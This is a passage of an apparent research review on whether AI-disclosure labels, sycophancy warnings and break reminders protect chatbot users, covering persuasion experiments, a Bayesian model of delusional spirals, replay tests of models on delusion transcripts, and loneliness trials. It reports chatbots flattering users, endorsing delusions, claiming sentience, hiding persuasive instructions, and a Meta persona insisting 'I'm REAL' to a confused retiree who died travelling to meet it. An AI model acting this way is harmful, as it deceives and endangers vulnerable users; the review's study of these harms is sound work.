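| AI label only | No detectable effect | No detectable effect | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Sycophancy warning | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Sycophancy warning with harms | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The plain AI label had no statistically significant effect on anything the researchers measured. Both sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. None of the effects in the last two columns was statistically significant, so Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change people's opinion of a sycophantic chatbot but don't reduce its influence on them.

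The evidence for that conclusion is stronger for the plain label than for the warnings. Before collecting data, the researchers decided that an effect smaller than 0.15 would be too small to matter. The 95% confidence intervals for the plain label extend to about that size at most. For the two warnings, the intervals for people's belief that they were right extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so the warnings may have reduced certainty about as much as they reduced trust, though even that would be a small effect. The experiment also had no group that talked to a less agreeable chatbot, so it relies on earlier studies to show that the chatbot had an influence that a label or warning could reduce.

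Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why a warning might lower people's trust in a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. The warnings didn't change how understood, validated and cared for people felt, and sycophancy may work through those feelings. People may also accept that flattery sways others while doubting that it sways them. Earlier research similarly found that flattery between humans can affect people's behaviour even when they recognise it as insincere.

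### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that argued with people instead of agreeing with them. In the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure duty took effect, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with it for two to six turns. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them of a given position with facts and evidence, and not to reveal this goal. Everyone knew the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy.

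The control group saw no label. A second group had to spend at least ten seconds on a page stating that their conversation partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person", and a banner repeated this during the chat. For the third group, the page also disclosed the position the chatbot would argue for, part of its actual instructions, and the fact that it was supposed to conceal its aim. Their banner also stated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

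On a scale from 0 to 100, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group and by 13.1 points with the AI label. When people also knew the chatbot's intent and instructions, it rose by only 6.3 points.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether the AI label's effect was too small to matter. A non-significant result in an ordinary test wouldn't show this, because the study might have been too small to detect an effect. The researchers decided in advance that an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction wouldn't matter. The estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a margin of about two points either way, so any average effect was well within that limit. Two further equivalence tests had the same result for how warmly people felt towards the chatbot and how manipulative they found it.

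Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but it told them little that was new. In every group, including the control group, which had no label, 98% to 99% of participants said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the control group even wrongly remembered seeing an AI label.

These figures also limit what the study could detect. One or two per cent of the control group is only five to ten people, so even a large effect of the label on those who didn't realise they were talking to an AI would hardly have shown in the average.

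Knowing that a chatbot is a machine may not stop someone from responding to it as if it had a mind. Computer scientists call one form of this the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot whose users credited it with far more understanding than it had. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare it to seeing faces in clouds. Fluent, responsive language gives the impression of a person behind it, which can persist even when the reader knows there isn't one.

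People who knew the chatbot's purpose argued back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about five points colder, though they were not significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so the smaller shift in their views did not come from giving up early. The disclosure reduced the chatbot's estimated influence on all 60 issues. However, about half of that influence remained even when people were explicitly told that the chatbot had instructions to change their minds.

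### How far the result on intent extends

Other experiments suggest that the benefit depends on what people learn and on whether they have a reason to resist. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to keep, some with a search engine and others with a chatbot. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When the chatbot had instructions to push sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one. When the researchers also warned people that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one.

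That drop of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant, although the margin of error allows for a real drop of about ten points. The shoppers had less reason to resist than the participants in the political experiment, because they had come for a book and a sponsored one might suit them. They also got a general warning with product labels, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's own instructions.

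Doubts about a chatbot's impartiality can make it less persuasive, even without full disclosure. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that the chatbot had learned from sources biased towards the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning reduced the change in their beliefs by 28%, and these participants argued back more.

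In that experiment, the chatbot argued for the consensus among academic economists, so people who were warned kept more of their misconceptions. Reducing a chatbot's influence protects people only when that influence is harmful. A notice that makes people sceptical of everything a chatbot writes could also make them ignore its advice to call a crisis line.

It is also unclear what an intent disclosure would contain for a companion chatbot. A notice can name a campaign bot's position, but a companion that validates its user's suspicions may have no instruction to do so, because the behaviour can come from training. In the closest test, by Ibrahim and colleagues, warnings accurately described the chatbot's behaviour but did not clearly reduce its influence. People may find it easier to resist someone who wants to change their mind than someone who tells them they were right.

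### Can a perfectly rational user resist flattery?

Perhaps warnings fail because people reason badly about them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, examined this with a mathematical model of a user who makes no errors of reasoning. Suppose she is unsure whether vaccines are safe and starts out giving each answer a 50% chance. In the model, they are safe. Each round of her conversation with a chatbot has four steps:

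1. She expresses an opinion, which the model draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, like headlines from the day's news. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot makes one claim about the evidence. With probability π, it makes whichever claim most strengthens the opinion she has just expressed, even if it has to invent the claim. Otherwise, it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
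4. She revises her belief using Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability.

A naive user assumes that every reply is impartial. Each report of danger therefore multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5), and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more reports of danger than of safety, she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

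If she happens to express a doubt, a sycophantic reply from the chatbot in the model supports it, which makes her more likely to express the same doubt in the next round. This happens even though the chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything in particular.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π, the probability that a reply is sycophantic. Spirals were very rare when the chatbot was never sycophantic, but became significantly more common even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the naive users spiralled. For comparison, they cite a 2025 study that found sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% in leading models.

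They then tried two remedies. The first was to stop the chatbot from inventing anything. This reduced the number of spirals but didn't eliminate them, because a chatbot limited to facts can still choose the ones that support the user's view.

The second was to inform the user exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, but not how often this one picks them that way. She estimated that during the conversation, and gave less weight to the replies if they agreed with her suspiciously often. Spirals became much rarer at every level of sycophancy, but were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the flattery was so obvious that she soon stopped believing it.

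With both remedies in place, the rate was still higher than with an impartial chatbot whenever π was 0.2 or more. The informed user was more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts than to one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

A perfect reasoner can still be misled, because knowing that some replies are flattery doesn't tell her which ones. She has to give each reply some weight, so an unlucky run of replies can lead her to a false conclusion.

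However, Bayes' rule keeps the remaining risk small. A reasoner who starts at even odds and understands her source correctly will reach 99% confidence in something false at most about one time in a hundred, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible at the start. Awareness therefore removes most of the danger in this model. Chandra and colleagues emphasise the remaining risk because so many people use chatbots.

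Real users reason less well than the user in the model, but they can also ask a doctor or a friend, while she hears only from the chatbot. The model is most useful for showing what protects her, which is knowing that the chatbot may flatter her. The notices required by Article 50 and SB 243 tell users only that the chatbot is an AI. Knowing that from the start would not change the naive user's calculations.

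### When people believe they are talking to a human

The label is more likely to matter when people don't already know what they are talking to. To test this, researchers have to deceive some of their participants.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) studied 554 British and American adults who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Some debated it for three rounds with a chatbot they knew was an AI. Others debated the same chatbot but believed it was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. To make this convincing, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 points among those who believed they were talking to a human.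 People also saw the supposed human as more neutral than the AI.

If that result holds generally, telling deceived people the truth would nearly halve a chatbot's influence on them. But the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have left that group with the most easily influenced participants.

An earlier experiment with a similar design found no difference. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told 955 people that they were talking either to an AI or to an "expert". The chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories and other unfounded claims by about the same amount in both groups. "Expert" only implied a human, and 21% of the people told this suspected an AI, but excluding them did not change the result. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the source may matter more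 for health topics, or that people have become warier of AI since then.

Research on written messages is mixed too. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes some experiments in which an AI label made arguments less persuasive and others in which it made little difference. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed people policy messages labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human, or not labelled at all. The messages changed people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The labels had no significant effect on this change, even though 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it.

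For companion chatbots, a label's effect on how close people feel may be more relevant. An AI label seems to weaken the emotional effect of a reply. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* recounts a 2024 study in which Yin, Jia and Wakslak compared supportive replies written by humans and by an AI. People generally rated the AI's replies as more supportive, but they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a later experiment in which an AI wrote every reply, and people rated the replies labeled as human as more empathetic.

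*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) extended this to the first stage of a relationship. German students spent 15 minutes exchanging increasingly personal answers with a partner. Without the students' knowledge, a human or an AI had written the partner's replies in advance. Students who believed their partner was an AI felt less close to it and wrote shorter answers, but still came to feel some closeness.

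These results show that disclosure helps prevent attachment, but only to a limited extent. They also show that someone who turns to a chatbot because nobody else is available may get less comfort from it after disclosure. That loss is easier to justify when the alternative is letting the person believe that a human cares about them. People also have an interest in not being deceived, whether or not the truth changes their behaviour, and no experiment on persuasion measures that interest.

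### The Meta chatbot that claimed to be real

The strongest case for disclosure is probably the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the events for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using his family's account and the transcript of his chats. Wongbandue had never fully recovered mentally from a stroke in 2017, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion. He began talking on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a character Meta had created. The conversation turned romantic, and the chatbot proposed that they meet.

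He repeatedly asked the chatbot whether she was real. It wrote "I'm REAL" and gave him a street address in New York, an apartment number and a door code. On 25 March 2025, he set out for the train in the dark, although his wife and daughter had tried to talk him out of going. He fell near a car park, injuring his head and neck, and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real people.

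Meta had disclosed that the character was an AI. A line at the top of the chat labeled the messages as AI-generated, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared next to her picture. Meta's internal rules for its chatbots ran to more than 200 pages and did not restrict them from claiming to be human.

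His daughter, Julie, told Horwitz that he would probably not have believed a woman was waiting for him if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. That seems plausible, because he was asking the question a disclosure is meant to answer. It isn't certain, since he was confused and had already ignored his family's warnings.

IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, publicly condemned Meta. Yet a law like New York's companion law might not have helped Wongbandue, because Meta could have argued that the line at the top of the chat was the opening notice the law requires. New York's own law was not in force at the time and would not have covered him in New Jersey. Washington's ban on chatbots presenting themselves as human addresses the problem more directly, since a truthful answer when he asked would have helped someone in his position more than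 a notice he may never have read.

### People the experiments leave out

Wongbandue would have been unlikely to take part in any of these studies. Ibrahim and colleagues, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, and Ballot and colleagues all recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr turned away people who failed basic coherence and attention checks, which is good practice for a survey but tends to exclude anyone who is confused. Kleinert and colleagues excluded students who had mental health problems or were in psychiatric treatment.

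The conversations also differed from those in the court cases. Participants exchanged a few messages with a chatbot they had not chosen and would not use again, and the researchers measured the effects straight afterwards. An eight-turn experiment cannot show how a label affects people after months of the kind of use that Adam Raine's parents describe, when a user may depend on the chatbot for comfort or have built a set of beliefs around it. People might stop noticing a constant banner, or it might help them keep some distance from the start.

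Researchers can't ethically induce delusions to test whether a label helps, so the evidence about delusional users comes mostly from individual cases. Chandra and colleagues describe two men whose chat transcripts journalists examined. Eugene Torres, an accountant, became convinced that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering them, which is more than an AI-identity disclosure would have told them, but they continued to spiral. Their cases show that suspicion is sometimes not enough to stop a spiral, but not how often it is enough, because journalists are unlikely to report on someone who grows suspicious and closes the app in the first week.

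## Are long conversations more dangerous than short ones?

People who call long conversations dangerous may mean that a chatbot's replies get worse as the conversation grows, or that heavy use harms the person. Either could be true without the other. A lonely student might spend three hours a day on a chatbot in thirty short conversations, so the model's context never gets long. An office worker might have a single conversation of more than 300 messages and come to no harm.

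The claim about the chatbot has experimental support, though only from the transcripts of 18 people. The evidence about heavy use is weaker, because none of the main trials assigned anyone to use a chatbot for hours a day.

### What OpenAI has reported about long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not say how often this happened or how many messages it took. There is still reason to take the admission seriously, because the company can see its own traffic and had little to gain from making it.

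Two months later, OpenAI reported progress in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a test built from long conversations that were especially likely to cause failures. In May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that "safe-response performance" had improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm.

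These figures are hard to reconcile unless the tests differed. If the second figure means that safe responses became 50% more common, the earlier model gave them at most two-thirds of the time. The 2025 test included users who explicitly asked for self-harm instructions. The 2026 test measured whether the model noticed a risk that emerged gradually, which is probably harder. OpenAI gave no message counts for either test, so outsiders can't tell what it counts as a long conversation.

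### Replaying real conversations to newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of length using real transcripts. Users who reported delusions or other psychological harm had donated these for an earlier study. The researchers cut the conversations into excerpts of up to 20 messages and selected 589 in which the original chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had clearly shown at least one of 16 behaviours. Most of the behaviours are worrying, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring love for the user, but two are protective (discouraging self-harm and violence).

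They then gave each excerpt to a newer model, one user message at a time. The model received the real conversation up to that message, including the original chatbot's replies, and wrote the next reply. An LLM judge, a language model that scores messages, rated the reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question, and a score at or above a set cut-off counted as showing the behaviour. For the next user message, the researchers went back to the original transcript and left out the new model's reply, so the model could not calm the user down or make things worse.

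The researchers tested the effect of length on only one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, by adding up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each excerpt. In replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the excerpt alone and 41.1% of the time with the preceding 350 messages included. With more history, it also discouraged violence less often and wrote more delusional replies.

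The 30.0% and 41.1% are based on every reply in an excerpt, including replies to messages about something else, so even an ideal chatbot might not discourage self-harm every time. The figures therefore don't measure how often GPT-5.4 mishandles suicidal users. Failing to discourage self-harm is also different from helping with it, which GPT-5.4 never did in the main test.

The increase is more informative than either rate, but the two rates aren't fully comparable because they come from different sets of excerpts. The researchers could add 350 messages only to excerpts with at least that many messages before them. They published a second analysis that used the same set of excerpts throughout for delusional replies and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm. The self-harm excerpts also came from only six people.

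### Is it the length or the content?

A long history may make replies worse simply because it contains more bad examples. If the original chatbot declared its love in half of its replies, a model that continues the conversation may do the same. Moore and colleagues tried to separate the effect of these examples from that of length with a regression that included both the number of added messages and the share of earlier chatbot replies that showed the same behaviour.

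With that share held constant, each additional 100 messages had these effects on GPT-5.4:

- replies that expressed love, friendship or a unique bond became about 6 percentage points more common;
- delusional replies became about 4 points more common;
- replies that discouraged self-harm or violence became about 4 points less common;
- sycophancy and help with self-harm or violence showed no clear change.

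These effects add up over a long conversation. Four points per hundred messages would come to 14 points over 350 messages, so the bad examples in the chatbot's earlier replies don't seem to explain the decline in protective replies.

That still doesn't prove that length alone is the cause. The added history also contains many messages from the user, often about the same delusion or crisis, and the regression doesn't account for those. To isolate length, researchers would need to put 350 messages about cooking or homework in front of the same excerpts. The results so far show only that long histories with this kind of content make replies worse. This matters for laws that rely on a timer, because a timer goes off after the same amount of time whether the user is discussing homework or conspiracy theories.

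A timer also measures context poorly. At the peak rate his parents allege, Adam Raine would have reached 350 messages in about half a day. Someone who writes to a chatbot for ten minutes each evening might take weeks to reach that number and never trigger a three-hour reminder.

### Newer models are not always safer

The table lists how often some of the models in DelusionEval showed three of the behaviours when given only the short excerpts. The last row gives the rates for the chatbots the users originally talked to.

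| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented itself as sentient | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 52.3% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 25.4% |
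| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Alibaba Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Alibaba Qwen3.5-397B | 19.4% | 26.7% | 14.0% |
| xAI Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |

OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, but GPT-4o had endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo. Larger models were not reliably better. The smaller Qwen model endorsed fewer delusions than the larger one but almost never discouraged self-harm, so a single measure can be misleading. Letting a model reason longer before replying made little difference.

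Moore and colleagues advise against comparing the companies, because they released their models at different times. The models are also no longer the latest. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant was already ChatGPT's default in May 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since. The researchers varied the amount of history only for GPT-5.4, so we don't know whether other models, including its successors, decline in the same way.

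The replay method could make models look safer or more dangerous than they are in use. When the researchers replayed the excerpts to GPT-4o, 50.3% of its replies were delusional, compared with 86.2% of the replies in the original transcripts, most of which GPT-4o had written. Some of this gap is expected, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot went wrong. But the consumer product may also have had hidden instructions and a memory of other conversations, which the replay lacked, so the method may make models look safer than they are. It could also make a newer model look more dangerous, because the model has to continue from hundreds of replies that another model wrote, when its own replies might never have led the conversation to that point.

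### How a chatbot's own replies can sustain a delusion

If a chatbot has spent an hour confirming that the user has awakened a conscious machine, a reply that denies this would fit badly with the conversation so far. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much this pull towards consistency matters, using 390,447 messages from 19 people, largely the same transcripts that DelusionEval used.

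A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades with each turn. In this model, a delusional message from the user or the chatbot can affect the later messages of both.

Each of these four paths contributes β × z to the log-odds of another delusional message. The quantity z jumps whenever a delusional message appears and then decays exponentially. The coefficient β determines how much a given value of z changes the log-odds. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for a message's influence to halve.

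| Path of influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

When a user brings up a delusion, it strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but most of that effect is gone two turns later. On average, the chatbot's own earlier messages influence its replies much more, roughly tripling the odds that a reply endorses a delusion. Each of the other paths of influence, including the user's on the chatbot, multiplies the odds by about 1.3 to 1.5.

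The chatbot's influence on itself has a half-life of only two and a half turns, but it can keep a delusion going for weeks because a new delusional reply often arrives before the influence of the last one has faded. When this self-influence was high, it tended to remain high for up to 17 of the chatbot's messages, compared with only four for the user's influence on the chatbot. Users' influence on themselves faded almost as slowly, but they wrote delusional messages about half as often, which is probably why less of it built up. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps turning after the user pushes it.

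In one DelusionEval conversation with a Qwen model, for example, a user wanted to travel the world telling people how her AI came into being and urging them to honour their own AI's autonomy. In the reasoning it generated before replying, the model treated the conversation as an established romantic role-play. That reasoning included a caution against claiming to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but the model kept the persona and told her that this was the mission it was born for. She may not have known that the model was treating their relationship as fiction.

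The statistical evidence suggests that the chatbot influences the user, but doesn't prove it. The model fitted the data significantly worse when the researchers removed this influence, so the chatbot's messages help to predict what the user writes next, even after accounting for the user's earlier messages. But something outside the conversation, such as a sleepless night, could make a user's messages more delusional for several hours and draw similar replies from the chatbot.

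The finding about self-consistency has a similar weakness, because a chatbot might write ten delusional replies in a row because the user stays on the same subject. The labels were also imperfect. Human raters agreed with 75% of the delusional labels on chatbot messages and 67% of those on user messages.

If the mechanism is real, a break from the screen may do little when the user returns to the same conversation, because the old replies are still in the context. Starting a new conversation would remove them, unless the chatbot's memory carries them over. Mehta and colleagues argue that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply as well as whether it avoids one.

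### Does more use make people lonelier?

The best-known evidence on heavy use comes from the trial by OpenAI and MIT. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

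The researchers let participants choose how long to talk, and participants' daily averages ranged from one to 28 minutes. Longer use was associated with more loneliness, isolation, dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for people's scores at the start. So although the study was a randomised trial, its finding about heavy use is only a correlation.

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but so did time spent with other people. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

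The trial's published accounts also differ on the effects of the conditions the researchers did assign. The March 2025 version reports that people who used the voice modes were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, at least at low levels of use, and that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness. The abstract of another version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects from any assigned condition.

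One possible reason is that the March analysis adjusted for how long people talked, which the conditions had affected. People using voice talked for longer, so voice and text users who spent equal time on the chatbot may be different kinds of people. Longer use is linked to worse outcomes in both versions.

#### Trials with a group that did not use the chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in the quality of their social lives. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

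The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it would probably have missed an effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. It is therefore good evidence against a large average effect of light use, but it can't rule out a modest one in either direction.

Some participants believed Replika had changed their lives more than other measures suggested. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger and more positive effects on their relationships with family and friends, but their scores on a separate scale of social health showed no such pattern.

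A much larger experiment found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The experiment had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The AI group found the conversations pleasant, but became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone.

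This experiment randomly chose who was asked to talk to an AI, so it is the best evidence that regular personal conversations with one can make people lonelier. But the harm may be small, since Fréget and colleagues' *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) aimed for a sample large enough to detect an effect of only 0.06 standard deviations. The experiment also asked for just one brief conversation a day, so it provides little evidence about heavy use.

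It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the AI. The control group had no new activity, while the other group both talked to an AI and spent time each day on their feelings and worries. The researchers had listed rumination in advance as a possible mechanism, along with AI replacing human company. Keeping a diary about one's problems might have had some of the same effect.

A smaller student trial did include a diary group. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students texted another student, used a chatbot or kept a diary. After two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely, although the chatbot had expressed more empathy than the human partners did. The researchers suggest that people may also need to care for someone else. The trial doesn't support the idea that a chatbot relieves loneliness, but it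 didn't reproduce the French result either.

#### Studies that found a benefit

Other research, by contrast, suggests that talking to chatbots can help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a Harvard study by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, found that 15-minute conversations over a week eased loneliness. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a randomised trial in which students followed a detailed plan of conversations with Replika, while a control group had access to counselling and mental health events. Osmonbekov also mentions a New York pilot programme that reported a decline in loneliness among nearly 1,000 older adults who used a chatbot, though this doesn't show that the chatbot caused the decline.

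Timing may explain part of the conflict. A conversation can bring relief for an evening but leave someone slightly less likely to ring a friend over the next month. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that this could happen when an AI conversation reinforces a grievance or prolongs brooding. The effect also depends on what the conversation replaces. A widow who has nobody to eat with loses little by talking to a chatbot over dinner, while a person with family in the next room may lose more. The French experiment drew on the general adult population, in which most people presumably have some human company to give up.

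None of these trials involved use nearly as heavy as the court cases describe. The heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged 28 minutes a day, whereas Adam Raine's parents allege that he spent nearly four hours a day talking to a chatbot. We can learn very little about someone like him from the average effect among people who talk to a chatbot for ten minutes a day, whether that effect is good, bad or zero.

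### People in trouble may talk longer

A selection problem affects any comparison between people who chose to use chatbots heavily and people who didn't, including the one in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Suppose a woman loses her job in the second week of a study. She has more free time, feels more isolated and talks to a chatbot more. In the data, she looks like someone whom a chatbot has made lonely. Adjusting for how lonely she was at the start doesn't help, because she lost her job afterwards.

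Following people for longer at least lets researchers examine which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* is an observational study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. Its results depend on how loneliness is measured. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness when the measure was a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not predict a significant loss of connection.

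The second result is direct evidence for the selection problem, since it shows people turning to chatbots after they begin to feel disconnected. Loneliness could lead to chatbot use, and chatbot use could also add to loneliness. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

The court cases and donated transcripts are also a selected sample, because they come from people who had already come to harm. Someone in a crisis may write hundreds of messages because of the crisis, so long conversations in these records are weak evidence that length caused the harm. DelusionEval avoids part of this problem because the researchers, rather than the users, decided how much history the model received.

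Researchers can't do the same for people by assigning some of them to four hours of chatbot use a day, but they could ask heavy users to volunteer for a trial and limit chatbot use for a randomly chosen half. California's two-hour daily limit for children may soon provide a rougher test, because it won't apply to adults whose age the operator has established. Comparing heavy users just under 18 with those just over 18 could help show whether less time on a chatbot leaves people better off, though turning 18 also changes other things in a teenager's life.

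## Do repeated reminders and break prompts help heavy users?

Nobody appears to have published a trial of repeated reminders or break prompts on people who are already attached to a chatbot. The debate over reminders therefore relies on interviews, forum posts and inference. The evidence on break prompts is better but indirect. It comes from gambling and social media, and suggests that a message people can dismiss changes very little.

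### The argument that reminders could backfire

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue against reminders in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, an opinion paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the case against these reminders. People who seek out a companion chatbot already know that it isn't human, and they become attached anyway. Many confide in it because it isn't human and so won't judge them, tease them or turn their classmates against them. Confiding in someone tends to strengthen attachment, so a reminder might increase the dependence it is meant to prevent. It might also make isolated people feel worse by telling them that the only thing that makes them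 feel supported is not a person.

They worry most that a suicidal user who is told the companion doesn't exist in this reality might try to leave this reality to join it. In Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo mentions two teenagers who died after talking regularly to chatbots. Both had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. She says it is unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or whether outside stress and mental health problems led to both the interest and the chatbot use.

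Laestadius and Campos-Castillo object to reminding users at fixed intervals that a chatbot is AI, whatever state the user is in, but neither opposes honesty about what a chatbot is. Laestadius told a Milwaukee radio reporter that chatbots should never lie about being AI and that companies should not be allowed to market them ambiguously (Kokal, 2026, *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*).

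### How well the evidence supports it

The claim that users already know the chatbot isn't human has the most support. In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues searched a Reddit forum about Replika for words related to mental health and analysed 582 posts from 500 usernames, written between 2017 and 2021. Most of the posters recognised that Replika was not human. One wrote of their Replika that "she's not real", but also that the two of them really loved each other. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) similarly describes people who used Replika and ChatGPT for company and formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities.

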